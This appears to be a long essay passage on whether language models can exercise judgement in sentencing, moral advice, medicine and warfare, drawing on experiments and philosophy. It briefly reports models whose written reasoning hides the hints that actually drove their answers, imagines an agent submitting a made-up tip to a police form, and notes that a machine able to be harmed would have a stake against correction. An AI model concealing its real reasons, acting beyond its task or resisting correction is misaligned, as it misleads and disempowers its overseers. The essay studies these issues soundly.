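In an experiment, Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann asked 61 US federal judges which state's law governed a car accident that had badly injured a passenger. Under Nebraska law she would receive $750,000 for her pain and loss of enjoyment of life, while Kansas law capped the sum at $250,000. Figures in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) imply that among the judges who read one version of the file, about 54 per cent chose Nebraska and 46 per cent Kansas. Two of those judges picked at random would disagree about half the time (2 × 0.54 × 0.46 ≈ 0.50), and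 each disagreement would change the passenger's award by $500,000. The split is only approximate because the researchers spread the 61 judges over eight versions.

If the question of which law applied has one right answer, at least 46 per cent of those judges got it wrong, whichever answer is right.

### Language models as judges

Posner and Saran have tested language models on two experiments that other researchers designed for human judges. The first, in *Judge AI*, was an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. In the original experiment, 31 federal judges each received one of four versions of the case. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the general had either worked for reconciliation after the war or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His conduct after the war had no legal bearing on the appeal.

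Posner and Saran gave each version to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the general was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Across the experiment, the precedent affected GPT-4o's rulings but the general's character did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three gave reasons that supported the opposite ruling from the one they made, perhaps because they had only an hour.

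In the second experiment, which concerned a car accident, Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 200 times, and every time it reached the result that Klerman and Spamann had defined as legally correct. The human judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score, while two weaker models scored 50 per cent. The 200 runs show how consistent GPT-5 is, but they are not equivalent to a sample of 200 judges, because they put the same few questions to one model repeatedly.

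Whether the human judges were wrong is less clear. Half the files placed the court in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The other half placed it in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived, but Posner and Saran think the standard leaves room for other answers. If so, some of the recorded errors were legitimate uses of discretion. Discretion cannot explain all of them, because judges also departed from the firm rule about 23 per cent of the time, averaged over the four Wyoming files, compared with about 55 per cent for the South Dakota standard.

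Judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of the decisions, though the law required it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges disliked it. They may have been bending a general law to fit a woman with terrible injuries, which Aristotle might have recognised, although a Kansas legislator might have said they were ignoring a statute. Some judges may just have misread in the file where she lived.

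Law students had also taken the war crimes test, and they followed precedent much as GPT-4o did. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" *Judge AI* treats this resemblance as evidence that the model is a worse judge than the professionals. But students could be worse judges overall and still better at setting aside a defendant's charm. Some newer models also resemble the students only loosely. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, and the model counted as student-like only because its rate differed from the judges' by about 60.

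### Moral advice

Moral advice can't be checked against precedent, so researchers have mostly asked people to rate it. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people read advice on 50 dilemmas and rated the model's as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

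The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that a hurried online rater may not appreciate an answer Appiah has thought about at length. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) partly answered this objection by including MBA students and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics among its raters. The study used columns published after GPT-4's release and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that the styles would match. Raters who did not know the source preferred GPT-4's advice in 57 per cent of choices. The experts did so in 55.5 per cent, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split or a moderate preference for Appiah.

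All these studies measure how good the advice seems, which is a poor guide in medicine, where answers can be wrong. Digital Health Insights (2025) reports an MIT experiment in which 300 people rated AI medical answers as more trustworthy than doctors' even when the AI was wrong. The answers came from GPT-3, according to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, so the finding is evidence about readers but only weak evidence about current models. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) also looked at what happened after people received advice. In a randomised trial, 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o about their health, careers or relationships. They tended to take its advice but were no better off for it. The trial covered a single short conversation, and nobody knows how Appiah's readers fare.

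Meincke and colleagues also found that much of people's resistance to moral advice from machines faded once they had read some. When asked in advance, 72.6 per cent wanted a human adviser. Among people who saw both answers and knew which was which, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's. A social limit on machine moral advice may not last if it depends on people not having read any.

### Clinical decisions

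Diagnosis allows a fairer comparison, because the correct answer often becomes known. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, Tao Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors playing patients consult either AMIE, a Google language model, or one of 20 primary care doctors. Neither the actors nor the specialists who assessed the 159 scenarios knew which was which. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, and the specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, including empathy. However, the consultations took place by text chat, which suits a language model but is not how most doctors work.

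*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system had to ask questions and order tests one at a time, as a doctor would. Its most accurate configuration diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly. Practising doctors averaged 20 per cent on a subset, working without the colleagues, books or search engines they would normally use. Because the cases were unusual, the result counts against the general claim that machines can handle only routine ones.

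In *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department, a harder test than published puzzles. At triage, when the record contains the least information, the model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for the doctors. The doctors, like the model, had only the written record and could not see the patients, and no treatment depended on the answers.

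Choosing a treatment is closer to judgement in this report's sense than naming a disease is. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors what to do next in five cases. They graded the answers against a scoring guide that a panel of experts had agreed on, so a high score means choosing as those experts would. Doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors using ordinary references, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors using it. None of these studies covers a decision like whether to withdraw the ventilator, where the wife and the son disagree.

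### Where machines go wrong

A model can score well on average without reasoning reliably. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) took medical exam questions that models answered well and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A doctor who understood the problem should still answer correctly. The accuracy of six models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points, with the smallest drops in models that reason step by step. Those models are now old, but the test shows why success on familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

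Models can also give different answers when a question is reworded, or even when it is repeated exactly. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models could change their answers to moral dilemmas when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats the example of Delphi, an older system that rated genocide as wrong but rated it acceptable "if it creates jobs". Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of a set of legal disputes, even with identical wording and the models' randomness set to zero.

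Sensitivity to phrasing is a machine's version of noise. What happens to a defendant can depend on which judge hears the case, and with a machine it could depend on how a clerk phrased the question. Lawyers would soon learn which phrasings help their clients. The problem seems to be shrinking in some settings. When Posner and Saran changed their instructions to GPT-5, for instance by telling it that it was in an experiment, its rulings in a car accident case stayed the same.

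Consistency is also a risk, because every copy of a model can make the same mistake. GPT-4.1 got the South Dakota cases right in every run and the Wyoming cases wrong in every run. It seems to have favoured the law of the state where both parties lived, regardless of which rule the court had to follow. If Wyoming's courts all relied on it, they would decide every such case wrongly, and an appeal to another copy would not help. Human judges' errors are more scattered, which is unfair to people who are assigned the wrong judge, but disagreement between judges at least alerts a higher court to an issue it needs to settle.

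In these tests, the model also receives a file and has to give an answer. A model working as an agent has to judge whether to act at all. Suppose an agent testing web forms finds a police page for tips about unsolved murders. It submits the form to see whether it works, and detectives receive a made-up tip. None of the experiments described here tests for this mistake, so a model could score perfectly on all of them and still make it.

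### What would count as the better judgement

Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, considers what would follow if someone could show that robot judges were more accurate than human ones. The accuracy of bail decisions can be tested by checking whether defendants return to court, but it is not clear what anyone would measure to test the accuracy of the bookkeeper's sentence.

The usual substitute is agreement with experts, as in the study by Goh and colleagues. This works where experts mostly agree, but it can never show that a machine is better than they are, because every disagreement with them counts as an error. Where experts are evenly divided, it shows almost nothing. Polling the public has a similar limit, which a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet makes precise. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the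 majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* applies this to AI trained on crowdsourced moral judgements. Such a system might do better than a typical person on easy questions, where most people are reliable, but there is no reason to expect this on hard ones. The same reasoning is an argument against using 900 raters to settle a dilemma that has divided philosophers.

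Consistency is easier to measure, but it doesn't show good judgement, since a judge who gives everyone the maximum sentence is perfectly consistent. The war crimes experiment used a better method, which is to change one fact at a time and check whether the decision responds to facts that matter and ignores those that don't. This can expose bad judgement even when nobody knows the right verdict. But someone must first decide which facts matter, and people disagree about that as well. *Judge AI* itself notes that a judge might take the general's remorse as a clue to what he had intended during the war. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, also warn against treating the absence of a human bias as proof of better judgement.

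Evaluators also have difficulty scoring models outside law and ethics, even on tasks as different from sentencing as AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

For a choice between 24 and 36 months, nobody has shown that machines judge better or worse than people, because there is no standard for comparing them. No evidence yet supports a capability limit on such decisions. Posner's preference for a human in close cases does not depend on such evidence. In his lecture, he said that he would want a person, not a language model, to flip the coin "so we can argue about it", a reason that applies even when the person decides no better than a coin.

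## Caring about the outcome and acting for the right reasons

Some philosophers think a machine could decide every case correctly and still lack something a judge or a soldier needs. One objection is that it would not care about the outcome. Another is that it would not act for reasons, so it could not act for the right ones. If either objection is sound, making the machine more accurate will not remove it.

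### Giving a damn

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith took over the phrase for his account of judgement. In Scientific American he adds that a system with judgement must face real threats to which it is vulnerable. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Judging a case requires caring about getting it right.
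2. Only something that can come to harm can care.
3. A machine cannot come to harm, because nothing is good or bad for it.
4. So a machine cannot judge.

Legal systems deliberately ensure that very little happens to a judge who passes a wrong sentence. US federal judges normally serve for life, on a salary that Congress cannot cut, and they must withdraw from any case in which they have a financial interest. If the judge in the bookkeeper's case stood to lose from the outcome, the bookkeeper could ask for a different judge. So the vulnerability that judgement requires can't be a personal stake in the case. Smith could mean, more generally, that creatures who can be hurt by mistakes learn to respect the difference between how things seem and how they are. That may well explain how people came to care about the truth, but it does not show that this is the only way to come to care about it.

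"Caring" can also mean either a pattern of conduct, such as rechecking a surprising result or asking for a missing document, or the feeling that lies behind such conduct in people. Judgement plausibly requires the conduct, but a machine might do the same things without being vulnerable to anything. It is more plausible that machines lack the feeling, but then Smith has to explain why judgement needs the feeling as well as the conduct.

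Suppose the bookkeeper's judge is conscientious but exhausted by the ninth sentencing of the day. The judge has read that the money went on a parent's care and meant to give that some weight, but imposes a sentence in the middle of the range without doing so. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call this a practical mistake: someone knows the facts and what matters morally, but fails to act on them, perhaps from fatigue. The judge cares about defendants, but that had no effect on the bookkeeper's sentence.

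Caring might still have helped earlier in the day, if it had led the judge to notice the tiredness and adjourn. But a machine that reliably flagged cases it was likely to get wrong would give much the same protection.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues directly that feeling is necessary. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie that kept promises and gave to charity would be a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. She thinks not, and she thinks algorithms are in the same position:

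1. Something that feels nothing cannot value anything.
2. Something that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz gives the example of someone who asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason, since it has never felt pain.

Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says she can't prove it of rocks either. There is still no agreed test for whether something has feelings. A language model's reports of feelings are poor evidence that it has them, because it learned to write from people who have feelings.

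Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a chess program with moral objections to its work could at least shut itself off in protest. Language models now often change an answer when a user offers an argument, and they refuse some tasks on moral grounds. Véliz could reply that this behaviour comes from training and does not reflect any conviction. She may be right, but her case would then depend on the claim that valuing requires feeling, and no longer on anything algorithms fail to do.

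In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) disputes that claim. Something that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough to work out what one ought to do. People have no idea what it is like to be an octopus in pain, yet they understand why hurting one is wrong. Véliz answers that a person needs only some experience of pain and pleasure, and can extend it to other cases. Semler points out that this is unreliable, because someone who assumes that depression is like their own ordinary sadness will misunderstand it.

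Both also cite psychopaths as an example. Véliz takes them as evidence that an intelligent person without moral emotion cannot appreciate morality. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality without being moved by it, and that many also have trouble controlling their own behaviour. Psychopaths differ from other people in too many ways to show what feeling alone contributes.

Semler concedes that nothing yet known has moral understanding without consciousness, so the argument is partly speculative. I think Véliz has given good grounds for believing that an unfeeling system would miss part of what pain is, but not for believing that it could not count pain as a reason. Semler also concludes that people who object to unfeeling robot judges have to say what feeling contributes to a sentence, whether a better decision or something prisoners are owed.

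Skerker and colleagues connect caring with mortality. They argue that people grasp what a life is worth by having projects of their own and knowing that they will die, and then recognising that the same is true of others. They conclude that an autonomous weapon is worse placed to grasp this than a sociopath, who at least values his own life. But they grant in a footnote that an experienced soldier may come to kill without much emotion. They therefore require a capacity to feel the weight of killing, which a soldier can have even if he does not feel it on a given day.

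### The indifferent soldier

Purves and colleagues offered a second argument in 2015, which does not depend on whether morality fits into rules. Even a weapon that always chose the right target, they argued, would not choose it for the right reasons:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon does not act for reasons at all.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons.
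4. So there is a moral objection to letting it decide whom to kill.

On one common view of acting for a reason, a belief and a desire together cause the action. On another, the agent takes some fact to count in favour of acting. Purves and colleagues think that a weapon has none of these states of mind and so cannot act for a reason on either view.

Purves and colleagues support the requirement to kill for the right reasons by drawing on the just war tradition, which requires a right intention in going to war, and on two imagined soldiers. *Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) describes the first, a racist who joins a just war because he hates the enemy. The second is a sociopath. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes the passage about him, in which he takes no pleasure in harming people but is "completely unmoved" by it, and may have enlisted because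 he loves following orders. Both soldiers kill only lawful targets. Purves and colleagues expect readers to feel that an army should not send either man, and they argue that sending an autonomous weapon is wrong for the same reason.

The racist is a poor comparison for the weapon, because he has a bad reason and the weapon is supposed to have none. It is also hard to believe that a man full of hatred would never break the rules, so readers who object to sending him may be thinking of what he will do later.

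The sociopath is a closer comparison, but he is a person, and people ought to care when they kill someone. We think something is wrong with him because he doesn't, and nobody thinks that of a landmine. Purves and colleagues accept the strange result that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They add that such a mine might still be better overall, since their objection is one consideration among others. If autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, using them could be right. So even if this argument succeeds, it does not support an absolute ban.

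Dombrovszki objects that self-driving cars also sometimes make life-and-death decisions, and few people want to ban them for not acting on reasons. A defender can say that a car is built to carry people and a weapon to kill them. That is a real difference in purpose, but the car doesn't act on reasons any more than the weapon does. A program that decided when to withdraw ventilators would be hard to classify by purpose, because it would be a medical program whose decisions regularly ended lives.

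Madock's own objection is less successful. He imagines nations settling their disputes by sending only robots into an empty zone, where nobody dies. He says that such a war would surely be permissible and that the right-reasons argument would forbid it. But that argument is about decisions to kill people, and nobody in his example makes such a decision.

### Soldiers as they are

The argument favours human soldiers only if they kill for the right reasons. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2015 paper, concede that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. They say that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines.

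In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines in Iraq agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted or had seen "staggering". The roboticist Ronald Arkin used the survey to argue that a machine could behave better than the average soldier. The survey answers reveal attitudes and can't show why anyone fired a particular shot, but they make it hard to assume that a person in charge will act for the right reasons.

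Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, argues that weapons that can't act for the wrong reasons are morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Only ideal troops would be preferable to the weapons on motive alone. Whether Young's conclusion follows depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose that nine soldiers in ten kill for the right reasons and the tenth kills out of hatred. If motives are all that matters, the weapon is preferable only if killing for no reason is less than a tenth as bad as killing out of hatred. Young's argument therefore requires killing for no reason to be close to harmless, while the argument by Purves and colleagues requires it to be seriously bad. The example of the sociopath was meant to settle how bad it is, but it can't, because a sociopath is a defective person and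 a weapon isn't.

### Whose reasons, and whether they matter

Perhaps the weapon doesn't need reasons because the people who send it have them. The philosopher Michael Robillard holds a version of this view, arguing that autonomous weapons make no real decisions and only carry out conditional orders that people programmed in advance. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who use weapons against them, not with the designers. Otherwise, an enemy might be entitled to kill a retired engineer for work on an aircraft thirty years ago.

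Under that answer, the commander's reasons still count. A commander who orders a missile to hit any radar transmitting from a certain hill has a reason for destroying whichever radar it hits. But a system might instead pick out the man by the truck from patterns it has learned. The commander's reason was to kill fighters in the area. That reason applies to the man if he is a fighter, but it takes no account of the people by the house or of anything else about him that might have counted against a strike. The answer therefore works best when the people giving the order have already considered the facts that matter in the particular case.

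A different reply is that motives don't affect what a person may do. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on his intentions rather than on facts about the factory and the hospital. On this view, the racist soldier acts permissibly when he kills a lawful target, and his hatred reflects only on his character.

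Many just war theorists disagree, because they think it matters whether a pilot intends civilian deaths or merely foresees them. But that distinction is a reason to condemn people with bad intentions, and Purves and colleagues need it to be a reason to condemn a weapon that has no intentions. Purves and colleagues could say that an army should still consider character when it chooses whom to send. It should, mainly because character affects what soldiers do when nobody is watching or their orders don't cover the situation, which for a machine is a question of reliability.

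Talbot, Jenkins and Purves (2017), whom Semler cites for the view that robots without consciousness cannot act for reasons, argue that non-agents may sometimes be preferable. A robot that is not an agent can't do wrong, any more than an avalanche can. If it kills a civilian by mistake, no soldier has done it or has to live with it. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also counts sparing soldiers psychological harm and guilt in favour of such weapons. Jenkins and Purves had taken a different view in the 2015 paper, which they wrote with a third co-author. They thought the burden on soldiers was a reason to choose people who could bear it, not to hand the decision to something that feels no burden. The benefit is also smaller if the guilt passes to the commander who launched the weapon.

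### Stated reasons and actual causes

Experiments can partly test whether a machine acts for reasons. Suppose a targeting system reports that it held fire because a child was near the house. Investigators can run the same scene without the child. If the system still holds fire, its explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. If it fires, they can put a dog where the child was to check whether any small moving shape would have stopped it. Semler proposes a similar standard for people. Someone who divides money between two claimants is responding to moral reasons only if they would change the division on learning, say, that one claimant had stolen from the other.

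Language models have often failed such tests. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Those models are now old, but the experiments show that a written chain of thought is not a reliable record of why a model gave its answer.

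People fail these tests too. In the war crimes experiment, the general's character affected the judges' rulings, but none of the judges mentioned sympathy. They may still have had reasons for their rulings, but the reasons they wrote down were incomplete. A model's stated reasons could be incomplete in the same way.

Suppose a machine's stated reasons match the causes of its output every time. Its explanations would be true, and useful to anyone checking them. But a thermostat with a card saying "I came on because the room was below 18 degrees" also gives a true explanation, and nobody thinks it has reasons. A person who holds fire for a child's sake differs from the thermostat partly in how much else they would do for her. They would warn the next patrol about her, and they would hold fire if she were asleep under a blanket. Researchers can test whether a machine would act in these ways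 too. They can also test how it responds to blame, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to be able to respond to it. If beliefs and desires are whatever states play the right role in producing such behaviour, as many philosophers hold, a machine that passed these tests would act for reasons.

If acting for a reason also requires consciousness, no experiment of this kind will show whether a machine acts for reasons. Experiments don't show that other people are conscious either. We assume they are because they are built and behave like us, but a machine is like us only in its behaviour.

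### If a machine came to have it

None of these conditions mentions human beings. Skerker and colleagues say explicitly that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked to agents who can weigh moral considerations, not to humans as such. Véliz suspects that only living bodies can feel, but that is a conjecture about where feeling comes from. So these arguments can't show that judgement will always belong to humans. They would stop applying to an artificial system that cared and acted for reasons, though such a system could also act for bad reasons.

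Madock thinks that a machine capable of human-level moral reasoning would be useless as a weapon. Armies want robots because they can send them into danger without owing them anything, and such a machine would deserve the same consideration as a soldier. He overstates the loss, since armies find soldiers useful despite owing them a good deal. Semler doubts that a machine would deserve this consideration just because it could reason morally, since a system without consciousness might be a moral agent and still have no welfare to protect.

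Véliz notes that nobody needs an algorithm's permission to modify it or switch it off, because it does not care about its own existence. A machine with the vulnerability that Smith asks for could come to harm and would care about that, so it would have something to lose whenever its operators wanted to correct it. Developers who want a machine to accept correction therefore have a reason to leave this vulnerability out, even if Smith is right that judgement requires it.

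## Decisions that accuracy does not settle

A more accurate machine would not help the judge choose between 24 and 36 months for the bookkeeper if the law permits both. Some decisions are open in this way because the law or an order leaves the choice to the decision-maker. Others are open because the reasons for each option do not make one better than the other. Still other decisions have a right answer, but finding it does not entitle anyone to impose it on others.

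### Mercy and refusal

Discretion is a recognised freedom to choose among permitted options, and mercy is one use of it. A merciful judge imposes less than the defendant deserves, although the defendant has no right to the reduction. Aristotle described a different kind of leniency, in which a judge corrects a law that is too general for the case. If stealing to pay for a parent's care makes the bookkeeper less blameworthy, a judge who takes it into account is just judging accurately what the bookkeeper deserves. A merciful judge would think the bookkeeper deserves 36 months and impose 24.

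The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy thought this left mercy with no proper place in a criminal court. He argued that if there is a sound reason for the reduction, justice already requires it, and if there isn't, the judge is treating similar people differently for no good reason. A lender may forgive a debt because the money is owed to the lender, but the bookkeeper's punishment isn't owed to the judge. One reply is that some reasons permit leniency without requiring it. If the bookkeeper's mother has a year to live, for example, the judge may shorten the sentence but does the bookkeeper no injustice by leaving it unchanged.

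A developer could write a rule that takes a third off the sentence of anyone with a dying parent, but every such defendant would then be entitled to the reduction, so it would no longer be mercy. A language model with permission to be lenient might sentence defendants just as a merciful judge would. Whether that would be mercy depends on who has the power to excuse someone from a punishment that the public imposes, and being skilled at sentencing does not give a model that power.

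People do not always use this freedom well. The general who had mocked the tribunal in the war crimes experiment would see the judges' sympathy for his counterpart as favouritism. A court that wants room for mercy has to accept some decisions like this, because a rule strict enough to prevent them would make mercy an entitlement.

In war, discretion can mean choosing not to fire. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and would not shoot. Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath. George Orwell, in the Spanish Civil War, saw a man running along a trench holding up his trousers, and wrote that such a man is visibly a fellow creature. Walzer accepts that the laws of war allowed both to fire, but he thinks their reluctance is central to why war has rules.

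Neither a weapon that shot the bather nor a soldier who spared him would have made an error. An army of perfectly accurate weapons could therefore kill more people than an army of soldiers would, without killing anyone unlawfully. Engineers could program a weapon to spare anyone undressed, but enemy soldiers would soon learn to undress to avoid being shot. Still, a soldier's refusal may protect nobody. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the bather.

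### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker outside Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to pass such warnings up the chain of command, and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

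Many people take this as proof that a human should stand between a warning and a nuclear war. They argue that a machine would have followed the procedure that Petrov did not follow. Petrov gave them some support when he spoke of a funny feeling in his gut and said he believed that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack.

But Petrov also gave reasons that amount to good inference from doubtful data. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new and did not trust it, and radar operators had seen nothing. A machine can combine evidence like this, although nobody has good figures for the chance of nuclear war. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000 and that one attack in 100 would open with only five missiles. The chance of a real five-missile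 attack is then 1 in 10 million a night. If the satellites falsely report five missiles on one night in 1,000, a false alarm is 10,000 times more likely than a real attack of that size.

There was also a correct answer about whether missiles were coming, so Petrov's case is more about accuracy than discretion. Discretion would have mattered if he had believed the attack was real. An officer who then refused to help retaliate, because killing millions of Americans would save nobody, would have resembled Graves.

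He is also famous partly because he was right. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two privates at a radar station in Hawaii reported a large formation of approaching aircraft. The lieutenant who took the call assumed they were American bombers due that day and told the privates not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to Pearl Harbor. The two cases support giving someone the time and the means to check a warning, such as a second system with different sensors, but they don't show that a person's hunch is the best check.

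### Options on a par

Reasons can also fail to settle a choice without anyone's orders leaving it open. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) calls a choice hard when each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Such choices can arise without ignorance, which people often blame for them. In Chang's example, you taste lemon sorbet and apple pie and find neither tastier. You then add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, yet you may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. If the two had been equally tasty to begin with, any improvement would have put the pie ahead, so they were not equal. You are not missing information, because you are the authority on how things taste to you. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they differ in kind but lie in the same neighbourhood of value.

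A program that gives every option a single score, u, cannot represent this. If u(pie) = u(sorbet) and the cream raises the pie's score, then u(pie with cream) > u(sorbet), which the taster denies. If the scores differ to begin with, one dessert is already better. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that adding a measure of uncertainty does not help. Someone who can't tell which option is better may reasonably toss a coin, but the fact that two options are on a par never justifies tossing one. Chang would let machines make decisions but have them recognise hard choices and refer those to people, which she describes in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) as expensive but possible.

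In Chang's view, a person torn between careers in philosophy and law can commit by putting their will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy. This gives them a new reason to choose philosophy, and they may then have most reason, all things considered, to become a philosopher.

This power is strange because Chang accepts that a person can withdraw a commitment a moment after making it. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think it is indeterminate which option is better in such cases. Chang answers that picking arbitrarily would then be fine, so their view does not explain why choosing a career is hard. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) denies that picking arbitrarily is always wrong in hard choices, and adds that a machine that stops to ask a person often defeats the purpose of automating.

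Chang also allows that a person facing a hard choice may rationally "drift" into one option without committing to it. Someone who accepts whatever a program picks is drifting, so on her account they make no mistake, but they lose a chance to settle what kind of person they will be. That loss is real when choosing whether to have children but small when choosing a toaster oven, which Chang says can also be a hard choice. Parity therefore doesn't distinguish consequential decisions from trivial ones. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* similarly concludes that whether to delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how high the stakes are. A doctor reading a scan for bleeding on the brain, for example, makes a grave decision that has a right answer.

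### Predicting what a patient would want

The man on the ventilator may face options that are on a par. Two more weeks of treatment offer a small chance of recovery, and withdrawing it offers a peaceful death. A quieter room would make the two weeks slightly better but would not settle the choice. He is unconscious, so he cannot commit to either option.

When a patient cannot decide, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. Relatives and other proxies get this wrong in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a program that might stand in for a proxy. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 each trained an agent based on GPT-4o to decide for them whether doctors should try to restart their heart. In the last of five scenarios, the patient had weeks to live and was barely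 conscious, the relatives disagreed, and the patient's earlier wishes were unclear. Across all five, participants and their agents agreed on 86.7 per cent of decisions.

No relatives took the same test, so that figure does not show that the program predicts people's wishes better than their families do. The participants had also entered their preferences beforehand, and they were imagining illnesses that might change their minds if they really had them. They disagreed about what the program was for. Some wanted help thinking the decision through, while others would have let the program decide as long as a person signed off.

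Suppose a later version were right 99 times in 100. If the man had a settled view, as his wife says he did, the program would be estimating a fact about him, and a more accurate estimate would be a good reason to prefer the program to his wife or son. But if he had no settled view and the options were on a par for him, the program could at most predict how he would have committed himself. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang says that machines can predict our commitments but cannot make them for us.

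This objection also applies to the relatives, because the man's wife cannot make his commitment any more than the program can. If Chang is right, his commitment would have settled the matter, but he cannot make it now, and her argument gives no reason to prefer a human substitute. Her proposal that machines should recognise hard choices could still help the doctor. A prediction that the man is 60 per cent likely to refuse treatment might mean that the evidence is thin, in which case the doctor should look for old letters or call his friends, or it might mean that he would have been torn, in which case there is no further evidence to find.

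While he was well, the man could have named the program as his proxy, as people now name a spouse. That choice would give the doctor a reason to follow the program even if the wife's guess was better. Without such a choice, the man's wife and son may each commit to a different course. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea to groups, whose members have different interests and unequal power, and treats their hard choices as political. One member's commitment does not bind the rest, so someone needs the authority to decide for all.

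### Being right and being in charge

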